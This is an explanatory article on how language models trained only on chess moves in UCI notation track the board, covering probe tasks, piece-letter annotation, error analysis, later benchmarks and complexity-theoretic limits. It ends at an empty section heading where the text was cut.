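# Board-state tracking in language models trained on chess moves

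## What was trained, and how can chess notation show what a model knows about the board?

A language model takes a sequence of tokens (words, parts of words or other symbols) and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the tokens that actually came next get higher probabilities. Most text describes a world that changes as the text goes on, as when people leave rooms or money moves between accounts. State tracking means working out the current state of such a world from the sequence of changes. It is hard to tell from ordinary prose whether a language model does this, because prose leaves out too much for anyone to write down the one correct state after each sentence.

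Every chess game starts from the same position and the rules fix exactly what each move does, so a short program can replay any list of moves and report what stands on every square. In *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* (2022), Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues used this to test small language models they had trained only on lists of moves, with no boards, diagrams or rules. Trained on 200,000 games, the models still chose legal moves about 98% of the time. A 2021 preprint of the work was titled *Learning Chess Blindfolded*, after the practice of playing from spoken moves alone.

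To continue a game legally, a model must infer whose turn it is, represent where both sides' pieces stand, pick a piece that can move, and send it to a square the rules allow. Predicting the move a strong player chose also takes some grasp of strategy.

The board state also includes more than the placement of the pieces. *CHESS-WORLD-MODEL* (Walker and Lyons, 2026), a recent benchmark built on the same idea, describes each position with 75 labels. Sixty-four give the contents of each square, and the other eleven cover the side to move, the remaining castling rights, any en passant capture (a special pawn capture available for one turn only) and two move counters. Walker and Lyons train their models directly on these labels, and the models must output the whole state after every move. The 2022 models were trained only to predict the next token, so any board tracking had to arise as a by-product,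 and the experimenters needed a way to detect it.

Earlier work on chess language models revealed little about how well a model tracks the board, because people judged the models mainly on how well they played. Slate Star Codex's *A Very Unlikely Chess Game* reports a game between the blog's author and a version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, that the programmer Shawn Presser had trained on chess games. The model handled the opening well and then lost its queen, apparently because the position resembled a standard opening but wasn't quite one. In *The Chess Transformer*, Noever, Ciolino and Kalin (2020) trained GPT-2 on 2.8 million games and looked for recognisable openings and plausible play. About 10% of its moves were illegal, and their interface for live games filtered those out. Filtering makes the model a more usable opponent, but it hides the illegal moves, which are the best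 evidence of where a model has lost track of the board.

### Writing moves so that a model can be questioned

Chess players normally write moves in standard algebraic notation, or SAN. Under the rules in *Appendix C. Algebraic Notation*, from the international chess federation (FIDE), a move consists of a letter for the piece and the square where it arrives. Bb5 means a bishop goes to b5. Pawns get no letter, so e4 means a pawn goes to e4. Players leave out the starting square unless two identical pieces could reach the same destination, in which case they add just enough of it to tell the pieces apart, as in Ngf3.

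Toshniwal and colleagues chose UCI notation instead. Rudolf Huber and Stefan Meyer-Kahlen designed UCI, the Universal Chess Interface, to let chess engines exchange plain-text commands with the programs that display the board. A UCI move gives the starting and ending squares but not the piece being moved, so the bishop move above becomes f1b5. The examples in Meyer-Kahlen's *UCI (=universal chess interface)* include e1g1 for White's kingside castling and e7e8q for a pawn that reaches the last rank and becomes a queen.

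A model trained on UCI notation has to infer much of what happens on the board. The move g1f3, for example, doesn't show that a knight moved. The model can infer that only from the fact that g1 holds a knight at the start of every game and no piece has moved from or to g1 since. Captures are written like any other move, and castling is written as a king move, although a rook moves too. In SAN, g1f3 is written Nf3, where N stands for knight.

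The paper's stated reason for preferring UCI, though, is that UCI lets the test identify a piece unambiguously by the square it stands on, while SAN does not. An appendix to the preprint version, *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* (2021), gives the example of the unfinished SAN game "e4 e5 Nf3 Nc6 d4 h6 B", where B could mean either of White's bishops because both can move. If the model continues with e3, the move is legal for the bishop on c1 but not for the one on f1. An experimenter using SAN has no way to specify that the question is about the f1 bishop.

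The next choice was how to cut the games into tokens. Each square name is a single token, so "e2e4 e7e5 g1f3" becomes the six tokens e2, e4, e7, e5, g1, f3. The full vocabulary has 77 entries:

- 64 square names
- 6 piece letters: P, N, B, R, Q and K
- 4 lower-case letters for promoted pawns: q, r, b and n
- 3 special symbols, for the beginning of a game, its end, and padding

The researchers first tried an extra token to mark the boundary between moves, but dropped it because the models did equally well without it and trained faster on the shorter sequences. Each square is a single token, so the model can't use spelling to tell that e2 and e4 are on the same file, or that e4 and e5 are neighbours. It must learn the board's geometry from how the tokens occur in games.

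Splitting each move into two tokens makes the test possible, because an experimenter can stop after the starting square and read the model's prediction for the rest of the move. Walker and Lyons encode each whole move as one token, which suits a model that outputs the board directly but doesn't let an experimenter stop partway through a move.

### The four tasks

This kind of test is a prompt probe: the experimenter feeds the model the beginning of a game plus one extra token, and takes the token with the highest predicted probability as the answer. There is no added classifier, and the model does exactly what it did in training. (Linear probes, which later researchers used, instead train a small classifier on the network's internal activations.)

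The paper's running example begins with these six moves:

e2e4 e7e5 g1f3 b8c6 d2d4 h7h6

Both sides have advanced their king's pawn two squares and brought out a knight. White then pushed the queen's pawn to d4, and Black made a small pawn move on the edge of the board. It is White's turn, and in the actual game White played f1b5.

Suppose the prompt token is f1. The model has learned that a move's ending square follows its starting square, so it next predicts where the piece on f1 will go. That piece is a bishop with five legal destinations: e2, d3, c4, b5 and a6. A prediction of g1 suggests that the model has not identified the piece as a bishop, since bishops move only diagonally. A prediction of g2 fits how a bishop moves, but White's own pawn is on that square, so the model is probably not tracking the pawn correctly.

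Now suppose the prompt is the letter N, for knight. In this format a piece letter comes before the starting square, so the model should name a square where a knight stands. White is to move and has knights on f3 and b1, so either square is correct. Black has knights on c6 and g8, and the letter N is the same for both colours, so a model that answered c6 would have located a knight but got the side to move wrong.

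Toshniwal and colleagues built four tasks from these two kinds of prompt. The "Actual" tasks ask about the piece that the player really moved next. The "Other" tasks ask about any piece that could legally have moved. For the example position the correct answers are:

| Task | Prompt | Answer matching the game | All legal answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| End-Actual | f1 | b5 | e2, d3, c4, b5, a6 |
| End-Other | f3 | none defined | d2, g1, h4, g5, e5 |
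| Start-Actual | B | f1 | f1, c1 |
| Start-Other | N | none defined | f3, b1 |

The End tasks test knowledge of how people play as well as knowledge of the board. Moving the bishop from f1 to b5 is among the most common moves in chess, so a model could predict it here from its frequency alone. This is less likely in End-Other, because the prompt can name a piece that the player did not move. The Start tasks test knowledge of piece locations more directly, but the piece must also be able to move legally. In the example position, White has rooks on a1 and h1, but only the one on h1 can move, so a1 would count as wrong for the prompt R.

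A single correct answer is evidence of tracking for only part of the board. For example, a model can determine that the f1 bishop can reach b5 from the bishop's position and the empty squares along its path, and the positions of Black's rooks hardly matter. Evidence that a model tracks the whole board must therefore come from many prompts over many positions.

### Adding piece letters during training

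Ordinary UCI contains no piece letters, so a model trained on it has never seen a prompt such as N. Its response would be meaningless, so it can't be tested on the Start tasks. "Randomly annotated piece type" (RAP) addresses this by adding the piece letter before each move in the training games with a fixed probability *p*. Pawns get the letter P, which SAN omits. At test time, the game history contains no piece letters, so the prompt is the only one the model sees.

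They also trained a comparison model with "always piece type", or AP, in which every move carries its letter in both training and testing. The paper calls this an oracle, because at test time it hands the model information that the others must work out. For the opening moves e2e4 e7e5 g1f3 the formats differ as follows:

| Format | Tokens in a training game | Piece letters in a test game |
|---|---|---|
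| Plain UCI | e2, e4, e7, e5, g1, f3 | none |
| RAP at 15% | e2, e4, P, e7, e5, g1, f3 | none |
| RAP at 100% | P, e2, e4, P, e7, e5, N, g1, f3 | none |
| AP | P, e2, e4, P, e7, e5, N, g1, f3 | on every move |

The percentage after RAP is *p*. A test game without letters is the plain UCI sequence in the first row. At 15%, a random minority of moves have letters, and the sequence shown is one possible outcome. At 100%, the training games look like AP games, but the test games have no letters, so the model is tested on a format that was not in its training data. Any value above zero creates some mismatch between training and test games, which would be expected to hurt performance. Toshniwal and colleagues guessed that the letters might still help by teaching the model more about which piece is where, and they did help when there were few training games.

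### Scoring the answers

Exact-move accuracy is the share of test cases in which the model's top prediction matches the move actually played. For the prompt f1, only b5 counts. This is a strict and somewhat unfair test of board tracking, since a model that tracks the position perfectly may predict another good move. The measure does not apply to the "Other" tasks, which have no played move to match.

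Legal-move accuracy is the share of cases in which the model's top prediction is legal. In an End task, the predicted square must be a legal destination for the piece in the prompt. In a Start task, it must hold a piece of the right type that can legally move. For the f1 prompt, a square picked at random would be legal about 8% of the time (5 of 64 squares).

R-precision tests more than the model's first choice. If a prompt has *R* legal answers, R-precision is the fraction of the model's *R* most probable tokens that are legal. For example, if the f1 bishop has five legal squares and the model's top five are b5, c4, d3, e2 and g1, the model scores 4 out of 5 because g1 is illegal, even though its first choice was legal. A model that had only memorised one popular move for each piece would score badly.

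The last measure, perplexity, concerns prediction of whole games and needs no prompts. For a set of *N* moves it is

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(m_i \mid m_1,\dots,m_{i-1})\right)$$

where $p(m_i \mid m_1,\dots,m_{i-1})$ is the probability the model gave to the move actually played, given the moves before it. If it gives f1 a probability of 0.5 and then b5 a probability of 0.4, the move f1b5 gets 0.2. A model that gave every move 0.2 would have a perplexity of 5, the same as if it were choosing blindly among five equally likely moves, so lower is better. The paper counts per move and not per token, which keeps formats with different numbers of tokens comparable. For the RAP models it also rules out piece letters as predictions when computing perplexity, because no letters occur in the test games.

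### The data and the models

The games came from Millionbase, a free collection of close to 2.9 million good-quality games. The researchers removed duplicates and games with fewer than 10 or more than 150 moves, which left about 2.5 million. A move here means one player's turn, so 150 moves is 75 by each side. They then randomly selected 200,000 games for training, 15,000 each for validation and testing, and another 50,000 for the prompt probes. The full training set is called Train-L. Two subsets of it, Train-M with 50,000 games and Train-S with 15,000, were used to test the effect of having less training data.

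The main model has the architecture of GPT2-small, the smallest version of GPT-2. It is a transformer, a type of network in which each position in a sequence can draw directly on every earlier position through attention. The model has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, represents each token with 768 numbers, and can read 512 tokens at once, enough for the longest game in the set even with a letter on every move. The researchers trained the weights from scratch, so the models could not have learned from chess books or websites beforehand. Training ran for up to 10 passes through the data and stopped early if the loss on the validation games began to rise. The researchers also used validation perplexity to choose the RAP probability, which was 25% for the two smaller training sets and 15% for the largest. For comparison, they trained two transformers that only approximate full attention,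 Reformer and Performer, and an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads a sequence step by step and carries forward a memory of fixed size.

The probes used 1,000 positions, each reached after 51 to 100 moves. None of these move sequences appeared in the training games, so a model could not answer by recalling a game it had seen. The researchers left out prompts about pawns because pawns have so few possible moves. The scores therefore describe knights, bishops, rooks, queens and kings, and pawns affect them mainly as obstacles and as pieces to capture.

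## How well do the models track the board from moves alone?

The models trained on plain UCI can take only the End tasks, because they have never seen a piece letter. Their scores in *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* depend heavily on the number of training games:

| Training games | End-Actual, legal | End-Other, legal | End-Actual, exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15,000 (Train-S) | 74.0% | 65.5% | 26.7% |
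| 50,000 (Train-M) | 92.9% | 85.8% | 42.2% |
| 200,000 (Train-L) | 97.7% | 91.9% | 52.0% |

On End-Actual prompts, the model trained on 15,000 games picks an illegal square about one time in four, and the model trained on 200,000 games does so about one time in 43. Even the weaker result is far above chance, since a piece in these prompts had about five legal squares on average, out of 64 on the board.

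Exact-move accuracy has a different baseline, 19.6%, which is how often a program would match the player's move if it tracked the board and applied the rules perfectly but chose at random among the legal squares. The Train-L model matches the player's move 52.0% of the time, so it has clearly learned a lot about how people play. This also raises its legal-move score, because people in recorded games play only legal moves.

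R-precision, which measures how well the model ranks legal squares above illegal ones, reaches only 85.6% on End-Actual with the largest training set, probably because the model learned from games rather than lists of legal moves. Suppose a rook can legally move to ten squares but would be captured immediately on six of them. Strong players almost never make those six moves, so training does little to raise their probability above that of an illegal square. A low rank for a legal square may therefore mean that the model has lost track of a piece, or only that players almost never make the move.

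### Kinds of illegal move

To find out what goes wrong, Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Chess Blindfolded*, sorted the illegal predictions by the rule they broke. This analysis is in the preprint but not in the conference paper. It has three main categories:

- **Syntax error:** the piece on the starting square could not make the move even on an empty board, as when a bishop moves straight up a file. The model has apparently got the type of piece wrong.
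- **Path obstruction:** the piece does move that way, but another piece blocks it. In the preprint's example, the model moves a bishop from e4 to b7 although a pawn stands on c6.
- **Pseudo-legal error:** the piece can make the move and nothing blocks it, but the player's own king is in check afterwards, which the rules forbid.

A few predictions fit none of these because no piece of any type could have reached the square. There were fewer than five of them for any model. The counts for the plain UCI models, out of 1,000 prompts each, are:

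| Error | Train-S | Train-M | Train-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| End-Actual: syntax | 168 | 16 | 1 |
| End-Actual: path obstruction | 48 | 30 | 10 |
| End-Actual: pseudo-legal | 40 | 25 | 12 |
| End-Other: syntax | 173 | 15 | 4 |
| End-Other: path obstruction | 90 | 54 | 26 |
| End-Other: pseudo-legal | 80 | 72 | 49 |

With few training games, most errors on End-Actual are syntax errors, which concern the identity of the moving piece. As the training set grows to 200,000 games, syntax errors fall by more than 99%, and 22 of the 23 remaining errors involve other pieces. Over the same range, errors involving blocked paths fall by about four fifths and those involving exposed kings by 70%.

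The questions differ in how much of the board a model must track. To identify the piece on f1, a model can find the last move that ended there and trace that piece back to its original square. Checking a rook's path requires the state of every square the rook would cross. Checking king safety requires the king's position, the enemy pieces that could attack it and the squares in between. Toshniwal and colleagues conclude that a model can learn to identify a piece given enough data, but that tracking all the other pieces remains hard even with large training sets.

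Some of the difference would arise even if the model tracked every square equally well. If it were right about each square 99% of the time, independently of the others, it would be right about all seven squares in a question that depended on seven only about 93% of the time. We also can't tell from the counts whether the model had the board wrong or misapplied a rule. A model that places every piece correctly but hasn't fully learned what check means would make the same pseudo-legal errors.

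In the Train-L model, these errors cluster in a few situations. When the king was already in check and the prompt named some other piece, the model's answer left the king in check in 7 of 26 cases on End-Actual and 16 of 33 on End-Other. Few answers are legal here, since the piece must capture the attacker or block it. In one example, Black's king is in check and the prompt names the queen on c8. Its only legal square is c7, where it blocks the check, but the model predicted c6. When there was no check and the prompt named a piece other than the king, the model made no pseudo-legal errors in over 1,400 prompts. The high average accuracy is therefore partly due to the many prompts in which king safety hardly restricts the answer.

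Path errors fit the same pattern. Rooks accounted for 17 of the 26 on End-Other, while knights, which jump over other pieces, accounted for one. Predicted moves that ran into another piece were also longer on average than the legal ones, so their legality depended on more squares.

### Why the "Other" prompts are harder

Even with the largest training set, legal-move accuracy is almost six points lower when the prompt names a piece that the player did not move. Nearly all the extra errors are moves that pass through another piece or leave the player's own king in check. The number of syntax errors is similar for both kinds of prompt, so the model identifies these pieces almost as well.

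A player normally moves a piece that has a useful move. A piece picked at random may have legal moves but no sensible ones, so the model gets less help from the habits it learned from real games. Kings also come up more often in the End-Other prompts (32%) than in the End-Actual prompts (13%), and king moves are especially prone to pseudo-legal errors.

The number of king prompts doesn't fully explain the difference, however. When the prompt named a king that was not in check, the Train-L model erred in 4 of 101 cases on End-Actual and 31 of 296 on End-Other. At the End-Actual rate, 296 prompts would have produced about 12 errors. The counts are small, but they suggest that the model does worse on king moves that players had no reason to make. Toshniwal and colleagues suggest that the model may be partly imitating how players in its training games avoid blocked paths and checks, without having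 learned a general procedure for avoiding them. So 91.9% is probably a better guide than 97.7% to how well the model can use the position when popular moves are no help.

### Limiting access to the history

Someone who can see a chess board and knows the castling and en passant rights can work out the legal moves without knowing how the players reached the position. The models receive only the moves, so the researchers tested what happens when a model has limited or approximate access to earlier ones.

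They restricted one transformer's attention to the 50 most recent tokens. In plain UCI that is 25 moves, whereas the test games had already run for 51 to 100. With the full history, a model can infer that a rook is still on a1 because a1 has never appeared. In a window of 25 moves, the absence of a1 shows only that nothing has happened there recently. The comparison also included Reformer, which uses hashing to pick out which earlier tokens to attend to, Performer, which estimates full attention with random features, and the LSTM. Legal-move accuracy on End-Actual was as follows:

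| Model | Train-S | Train-M | Train-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full attention | 74.0% | 92.9% | 97.7% |
| 50-token window | 69.5% | 86.0% | 95.8% (doubtful) |
| Reformer | 71.0% | 86.4% | 88.0% |
| Performer | 65.4% | 89.2% | 95.8% |
| LSTM | 60.2% | 73.8% | 93.4% |

Full attention does best at every training size. For Train-L, however, the preprint gives the 50-token window and Performer identical scores on all five measures, which is very unlikely for two different models. Performer's error counts exactly match its reported accuracies, so its row is sound. The window's row may be a copying mistake, and *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* repeats it unchanged. The evidence against a short window therefore comes from the two smaller training sets, where it scored 4.5 and 6.9 points lower than full attention.

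The LSTM differed from the main model in size as well as design, with 24 to 32 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) against 85 million. It also gained the most from extra data, and its deficit shrank from 19 points with 50,000 games to about 4 with 200,000. Reformer was hard to train on the largest set, where its training loss began to rise after a couple of passes through the data, and this may partly explain its poor score there.

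Trained on 15,000 games, Performer made 235 syntax errors on End-Actual, compared with 168 for the model with full attention. With 200,000 games, it made 8, compared with 1. Toshniwal and colleagues suggest that Performer's approximate attention may miss the earlier moves that determine which piece stands on the starting square.

They also trained transformers larger than the main model, GPT2-small. They thought that tuning dropout and other settings that guard against overfitting could further improve the larger models when training games were few. Transformers could therefore do better than GPT2-small did with the same games.

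### Human games and random games

All the test positions so far came from games between people, drawn from the same collection as the training games. Human games often repeat the same openings, pawn structures and piece placements. A model could do well by relying on these patterns, without learning exactly how each move changes the board.

In 2026, Walker and Lyons tested how well models track the board from moves alone, using 10 million games from the chess website Lichess. They counted a position as correct only if the model got all 75 labels of the board state right. One test set contains human games, and another contains games in which a program picked each move at random from the legal ones. The random games average 328 moves, compared with 69 for the human games, so a further test set cuts them to the lengths of the human games.

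They compared a transformer with three recent recurrent networks, called SLiCE, Mamba-3 and Gated DeltaNet. The table gives the share of positions that the transformer and Mamba-3 got completely right:

| Model | Parameters | Human games | Random games, human lengths | Random games, full length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 3.1 million | 26.7% | 12.4% | 2.6% |
| Mamba-3 | 3.3 million | 52.0% | 26.5% | 5.7% |
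| Transformer | 7.8 million | 74.4% | 39.1% | 8.6% |
| Mamba-3 | 8.7 million | 98.1% | 81.6% | 33.3% |
| Transformer | 18.1 million | 99.86% | 92.5% | 59.5% |
| Mamba-3 | 21.0 million | 99.94% | 97.5% | 68.8% |
| Transformer | 36.7 million | 99.96% | 97.4% | 72.9% |
| Mamba-3 | 43.3 million | 99.99% | 99.0% | 81.1% |

The larger models track the board almost perfectly on human games, and memorised positions don't explain this. About 23% of the human test positions also occur in the training data, but the largest transformer still gets 99.95% right when those are left out. Its error rate is about 0.04% on human games and 2.6% on random games of the same length. It tracks 99.6% of entire human games without a mistake, but only 76.6% of the random ones. Unfamiliar tokens don't explain this gap, because every move in the random games also occurs in the training games.

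The full-length random games are harder still. The largest transformer gets about 90% of positions right between moves 80 and 100, 38% between moves 320 and 340, and almost none after move 400. Some of these failures are errors in the move counters, which in long random games probably reach values that are rare in human play. The model also makes errors on the board itself, with all 64 squares correct in 81% of positions over the whole test set. Most individual labels are still right even late in a game, so a failed position typically has only a few wrong entries.

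These results show more than memorisation but less than a full grasp of the rules. A model that had only memorised common positions would not get 97% of random positions exactly right. But no model does equally well on human and random games of the same length, as it would if it had learned exactly how every move changes the board. Testing only on human games would have hidden this difference, because the larger models all score above 99.8% on them.

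The advantage of recurrent networks at small sizes seems to contradict the earlier result, in which the LSTM lost to the transformer. It isn't simply a matter of size, since Gated DeltaNet with 7.7 million parameters gets 99.1% of human positions right, against 74.4% for the slightly larger transformer. The newer networks update their memory in a different way from an LSTM. In simplified form, the update is

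$$h_t = A(m_t)\,h_{t-1} + b(m_t)$$

where $h_t$ is the memory after move $t$, $m_t$ is the move, and the matrix $A(m_t)$ determines how that move changes what was stored before. If $A$ is diagonal, each number in memory can only be scaled separately. If it contains larger blocks, the numbers within a block can mix. For SLiCE, allowing blocks raised accuracy on the length-matched random games by 5 to 22 points, depending on size. The versions with blocks also have more parameters, but one with 18.6 million still beat a diagonal version with 27.2 million.

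The two experiments also differ in training. Walker and Lyons teach their networks the whole board directly, including squares that don't affect what happens next. Their results therefore can't show how much of the board a next-move model learns, but they give a reason not to assume that a model whose moves are legal 97.7% of the time in human games would do as well in unusual ones.

### General-purpose language models

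Models trained on general text have had more trouble with chess, at least when they must answer at once. BIG-bench, a public collection of tests for language models, adopted the ending-square task. *Tracking World States with Language Models* (Harang, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o the moves of 10,000 Lichess games, cut off after 5 to 50 moves, and asked it to write out the board. It then checked whether random four-move continuations from that board were legal on the real one. The share of legal continuations fell from about 60% for the shortest games to 1.5% for the longest. *ChessArena* (2025) also found notably low accuracy when models reconstructed the board in blindfold play. Newer models can do much better if they reason in text before answering. *HalluWorld* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, May 2026) asked models about captures over a long sequence of moves without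 showing them the board. GPT-5.5 made no errors with reasoning on and erred 85.4% of the time with it off; for Claude Opus 4.6 the figures were 2.1% and 29.2%. The reasoning versions had up to 16,000 tokens for thinking, while the others had 256 tokens for their whole answer, so the gap may largely reflect the room to work through the game move by move. The smaller GPT-5.4-mini still erred on 75% of the questions with reasoning on. Reconstructing hidden moves from a final position is a different and harder problem. In *RetroChessBench* (Pricope, 2026), GPT-6 Astra succeeded at this in 2 of 24 attempts without tools and 6 of 24 with code, on puzzles chosen largely because the model had failed them before.

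## How much do piece annotations help, and why?

Piece letters supply a fact that plain UCI leaves out, namely which kind of piece is moving. RAP models see some letters during training only, and AP models see them all in training and testing. *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* compares the formats at each training size:

| Training games | Format | Perplexity | End-Actual, legal | End-Other, legal | End-Actual, exact |
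|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15,000 | Plain UCI | 23.6 | 74.0% | 65.5% | 26.7% |
| 15,000 | RAP | 15.9 | 88.4% | 80.4% | 33.3% |
| 15,000 | AP | 16.2 | 87.0% | 78.8% | 36.1% |
| 50,000 | Plain UCI | 11.6 | 92.9% | 85.8% | 42.2% |
| 50,000 | RAP | 10.4 | 94.9% | 87.9% | 45.9% |
| 50,000 | AP | 10.0 | 94.7% | 88.3% | 47.3% |
| 200,000 | Plain UCI | 7.7 | 97.7% | 91.9% | 52.0% |
| 200,000 | RAP | 7.4 | 97.0% | 93.1% | 54.7% |
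| 200,000 | AP | 7.2 | 98.2% | 95.2% | 56.7% |

With 15,000 training games, RAP cuts the illegal predictions on End-Actual from 260 to 116 per 1,000 prompts. Training on 50,000 plain games instead cuts them to 71, so adding the letters gives about three quarters of the improvement that comes from more than tripling the data. The gain from RAP shrinks to 2 percentage points with 50,000 games, and with 200,000 games RAP scores 0.7 points lower than plain UCI. That difference is seven prompts out of 1,000, about what chance alone would produce, so it isn't evidence that the letters do harm. The 1.2-point gain on End-Other with 200,000 games could also be due to chance.

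Perplexity is a more sensitive measure here because it covers 1.1 million moves. When the scores are converted to probabilities, RAP raises the typical probability of the move actually played from 4.2% to 6.3% with 15,000 training games, from 8.6% to 9.6% with 50,000, and from 13.0% to 13.5% with 200,000. The letters still help a little with the largest training set, but they help mainly when there is little training data.

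The researchers tested six letter probabilities from 5% to 100% and chose 25% for the two smaller training sets and 15% for the largest. On small training sets, even 50% worked better than no letters, but at 100% perplexity was so high that they left that result off their graph. They explain the pattern as a trade-off in which too few letters teach the model little and too many make the training games unlike the test games. The largest set also supplies plenty of letters at a low rate, because 15% of its 15 million moves is over two million letters, compared with about 275,000 for the smallest set at 25%.

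Letters also make it possible to run the Start tasks. The RAP model's legal-move accuracy on Start-Actual was 91.3% with 15,000 training games, 98.2% with 50,000 and 100.0% with 200,000. When the letter named a piece type that the player did not move, the model trained on the largest set still scored 99.6%. AP models scored about 99% or more at every size. RAP training had already given the model many examples of the same task, since every letter in a training game comes just before the square of a matching piece. The scores therefore show how well a transformer can learn to locate pieces, but they don't measure how well a plain UCI model does it.

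### Which errors the letters remove

The error counts for the models trained on 15,000 games show where the improvement comes from. On 1,000 End-Actual prompts they were:

| Error | Plain UCI | RAP | AP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax (wrong kind of move for the piece) | 168 | 20 | 1 |
| Path obstruction | 48 | 58 | 99 |
| Pseudo-legal (own king left in check) | 40 | 38 | 29 |

RAP removes 88% of the syntax errors and none of the path errors. Path errors rise from 48 to 58, but this probably comes from how errors are counted. Each illegal prediction is counted in only one category, so a prediction with the wrong piece type can't also count as a path error. Excluding prompts where the piece type was wrong, the plain model predicted a move blocked by another piece about 5.8% of the time, and the RAP model about 5.9%.

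Letters might help with types but not with blocked paths, because the last move that named a square is usually enough to tell whether it is occupied, whatever the piece's type. The square is occupied if a piece arrived there and empty if one left. (Castling and en passant are exceptions, because each changes a square that the move doesn't name.) King safety does depend on the types of the enemy pieces, and pseudo-legal errors on End-Other fell from 72 to 55 with 50,000 games and from 49 to 36 with 200,000, but rose from 80 to 81 with 15,000. The researchers saw no consistent trend outside syntax errors and concluded that better piece tracking does not necessarily reduce the other kinds.

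AP provides more information at test time than RAP, but the AP model trained on 15,000 games does slightly worse on legal moves. It almost never mistakes a piece's type, but it proposes moves blocked by other pieces about twice as often as the RAP model. The paper doesn't explain this, and the difference largely disappears with more training games.

With 200,000 training games, RAP hardly changes legal-move accuracy because the plain model made only one syntax error on End-Actual, so there were almost no errors that piece letters could prevent.

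### How a letter could teach piece tracking

The researchers suggested that letters help by giving the model extra supervision for tracking pieces, but they did not test how this works. A short example suggests two ways. Suppose a white knight has moved g1f3 and later f3e5, and the model must now predict where the piece on e5 will go. In plain UCI it has to follow the piece backwards:

1. The last move to end on e5 was f3e5, so the piece came from f3.
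2. The last move before that to end on f3 was g1f3, so it came from g1.
3. No earlier move ended on g1, so this is the piece that starts the game there, a knight.

The chain of moves that the model must follow to identify a piece gets longer each time the piece moves. If the training game has an N before f3e5, the model can identify the piece as a knight in one step. It can then learn how knights move from labelled examples before it is good at following chains. In plain UCI, it must learn both skills at once, and the only feedback is whether it predicted the right ending square. A wrong prediction could mean that it lost track of the piece or that it doesn't yet know how the piece moves.

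The second way annotations help is more direct. After the letter N, the next token in the training game is always a square with a knight of the right colour on it, so training on that token rewards the model for tracking where the knights are. An average game has about 75 moves, so at a 25% annotation rate it contains about 19 piece letters.

The test history has no letters, so the first way can't rely on them at test time. The model must also have learned to follow chains. When only 25% of moves have letters, it gets plenty of practice at this. At 100%, every piece's last move has a letter, so the model never needs to follow a chain, which may be part of why that setting fails so badly.

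The improvement from random letters is almost entirely in syntax errors. This makes it less likely that the letters help by adding noise, which can stop a model from memorising a small training set, because noise would probably reduce all kinds of error. The extra text is also unlikely to explain the improvement, since adding letters at a 25% rate makes the training games only an eighth longer.

LSTMs gain less consistently. With RAP, their legal-move accuracy on End-Actual went from 60.2% to 59.5% with 15,000 games, from 73.8% to 77.5% with 50,000, and from 93.4% to 92.8% with 200,000. Only the gain with 50,000 games is larger than chance would easily produce. One possible reason is that an LSTM can't look back at an earlier letter as a transformer can, so it has to carry each piece's type forward in memory with or without letters.

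### Why chess in UCI notation is hard in theory

Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024) proved in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* that tracking a chess position from UCI moves is among the hardest problems in the complexity class NC¹. If a widely held conjecture is true, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can track the position correctly in games of every length.

The classes describe how many steps a computation needs when it can do many things in parallel. TC⁰ contains the problems that a circuit can solve with a fixed number of layers of simple gates, however long the input is. The circuit may get wider for longer inputs, within limits, and its gates can check whether at least a certain number of their inputs are on. NC¹ circuits have simpler gates, but the number of layers can grow by a constant amount each time the input doubles in length. The conjecture is that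 some problems in NC¹ are not in TC⁰. Earlier work had shown that whatever a transformer computes in one pass is in TC⁰, because its number of layers is fixed.

*The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (2026) argues that because each new state depends on the previous one, a transformer that updates its state move by move must compute each state in a later layer than the last, and eventually runs out of layers. Writing intermediate results out as text avoids this, because the model can read them back in at the first layer. This may be part of why GPT-5.5 tracked a hidden board much better when it could reason first.

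The proof starts from a known hard problem in NC¹: given a long list of shuffles of five objects, say where an object ends up. Merrill and colleagues turn the objects into a black rook on a8 and black queens on b8, c8, d8 and e8. This sequence of twelve moves swaps the pieces on a8 and c8:

a8a7 a1b1 c8c6 b1a1 a7c7 a1b1 c6a6 b1a1 c7c8 a1b1 a6a8 b1a1

A white piece moves back and forth between a1 and b1 while Black makes the swap. Rooks and queens can both move in straight lines, so the sequence of moves is the same whichever of them is on a8. Similar sequences swap other pairs, and any shuffle is a series of swaps. A program that could always determine whether the rook is on a8 at the end would therefore also solve the shuffling problem.

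The proof depends on the notation. In SAN, every black move in the sequence would begin with R or Q, so the last move to a8 would show whether the rook was there. Merrill and colleagues note that standard notation may make tracking easier, and in this example it does so in the same way as a piece letter in RAP training.

The theorem is compatible with a score of 97.7% on real games, because it concerns getting every legal sequence right at every length, while the test positions came after 51 to 100 moves of ordinary play. The proof also leaves out the rule that repeated positions lead to a draw, which would cut its long shuffles short. Real games are also easier because the moves are spread over many pieces and most chains are short. The difficulty in the proof is telling which type of piece stands where, and the model trained on 200,000 games almost never got that wrong.

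For inputs of limited length, a fixed number of layers can be enough. A network can combine neighbouring updates in pairs, then combine the pairs, and so on, so that seven rounds cover more than 100 updates. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, measured how far this goes in practice. They trained transformers with 6 to 24 layers to track shuffles of five objects and found the longest input on which each depth stayed at least 95% accurate. The results fitted

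$$d = 4.8\log_2 n - 15.8$$

where $d$ is the number of layers and $n$ is the number of shuffles. The formula gives about 55 shuffles for 12 layers, the depth of the main chess model, and about 310 for 24. About five extra layers double the length a model can handle, whereas doubling its width adds only about seven shuffles. These figures don't carry over directly to chess, where a move changes only a few squares and the model must also learn the rules.

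Walker and Lyons built their benchmark to match the formal chess problem closely, and their transformer gets worse as random games get longer, but the theorem does not explain all of this decline. Gated DeltaNet, a recurrent network whose design should make it better at tracking, beat the largest transformer on random games of human length (98.7% against 97.4%). On the full-length games it fell to 61.2%, below the transformer's 72.9%. Long games evidently cause other problems too, including unusual move counts.

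### Adding state information to ordinary text

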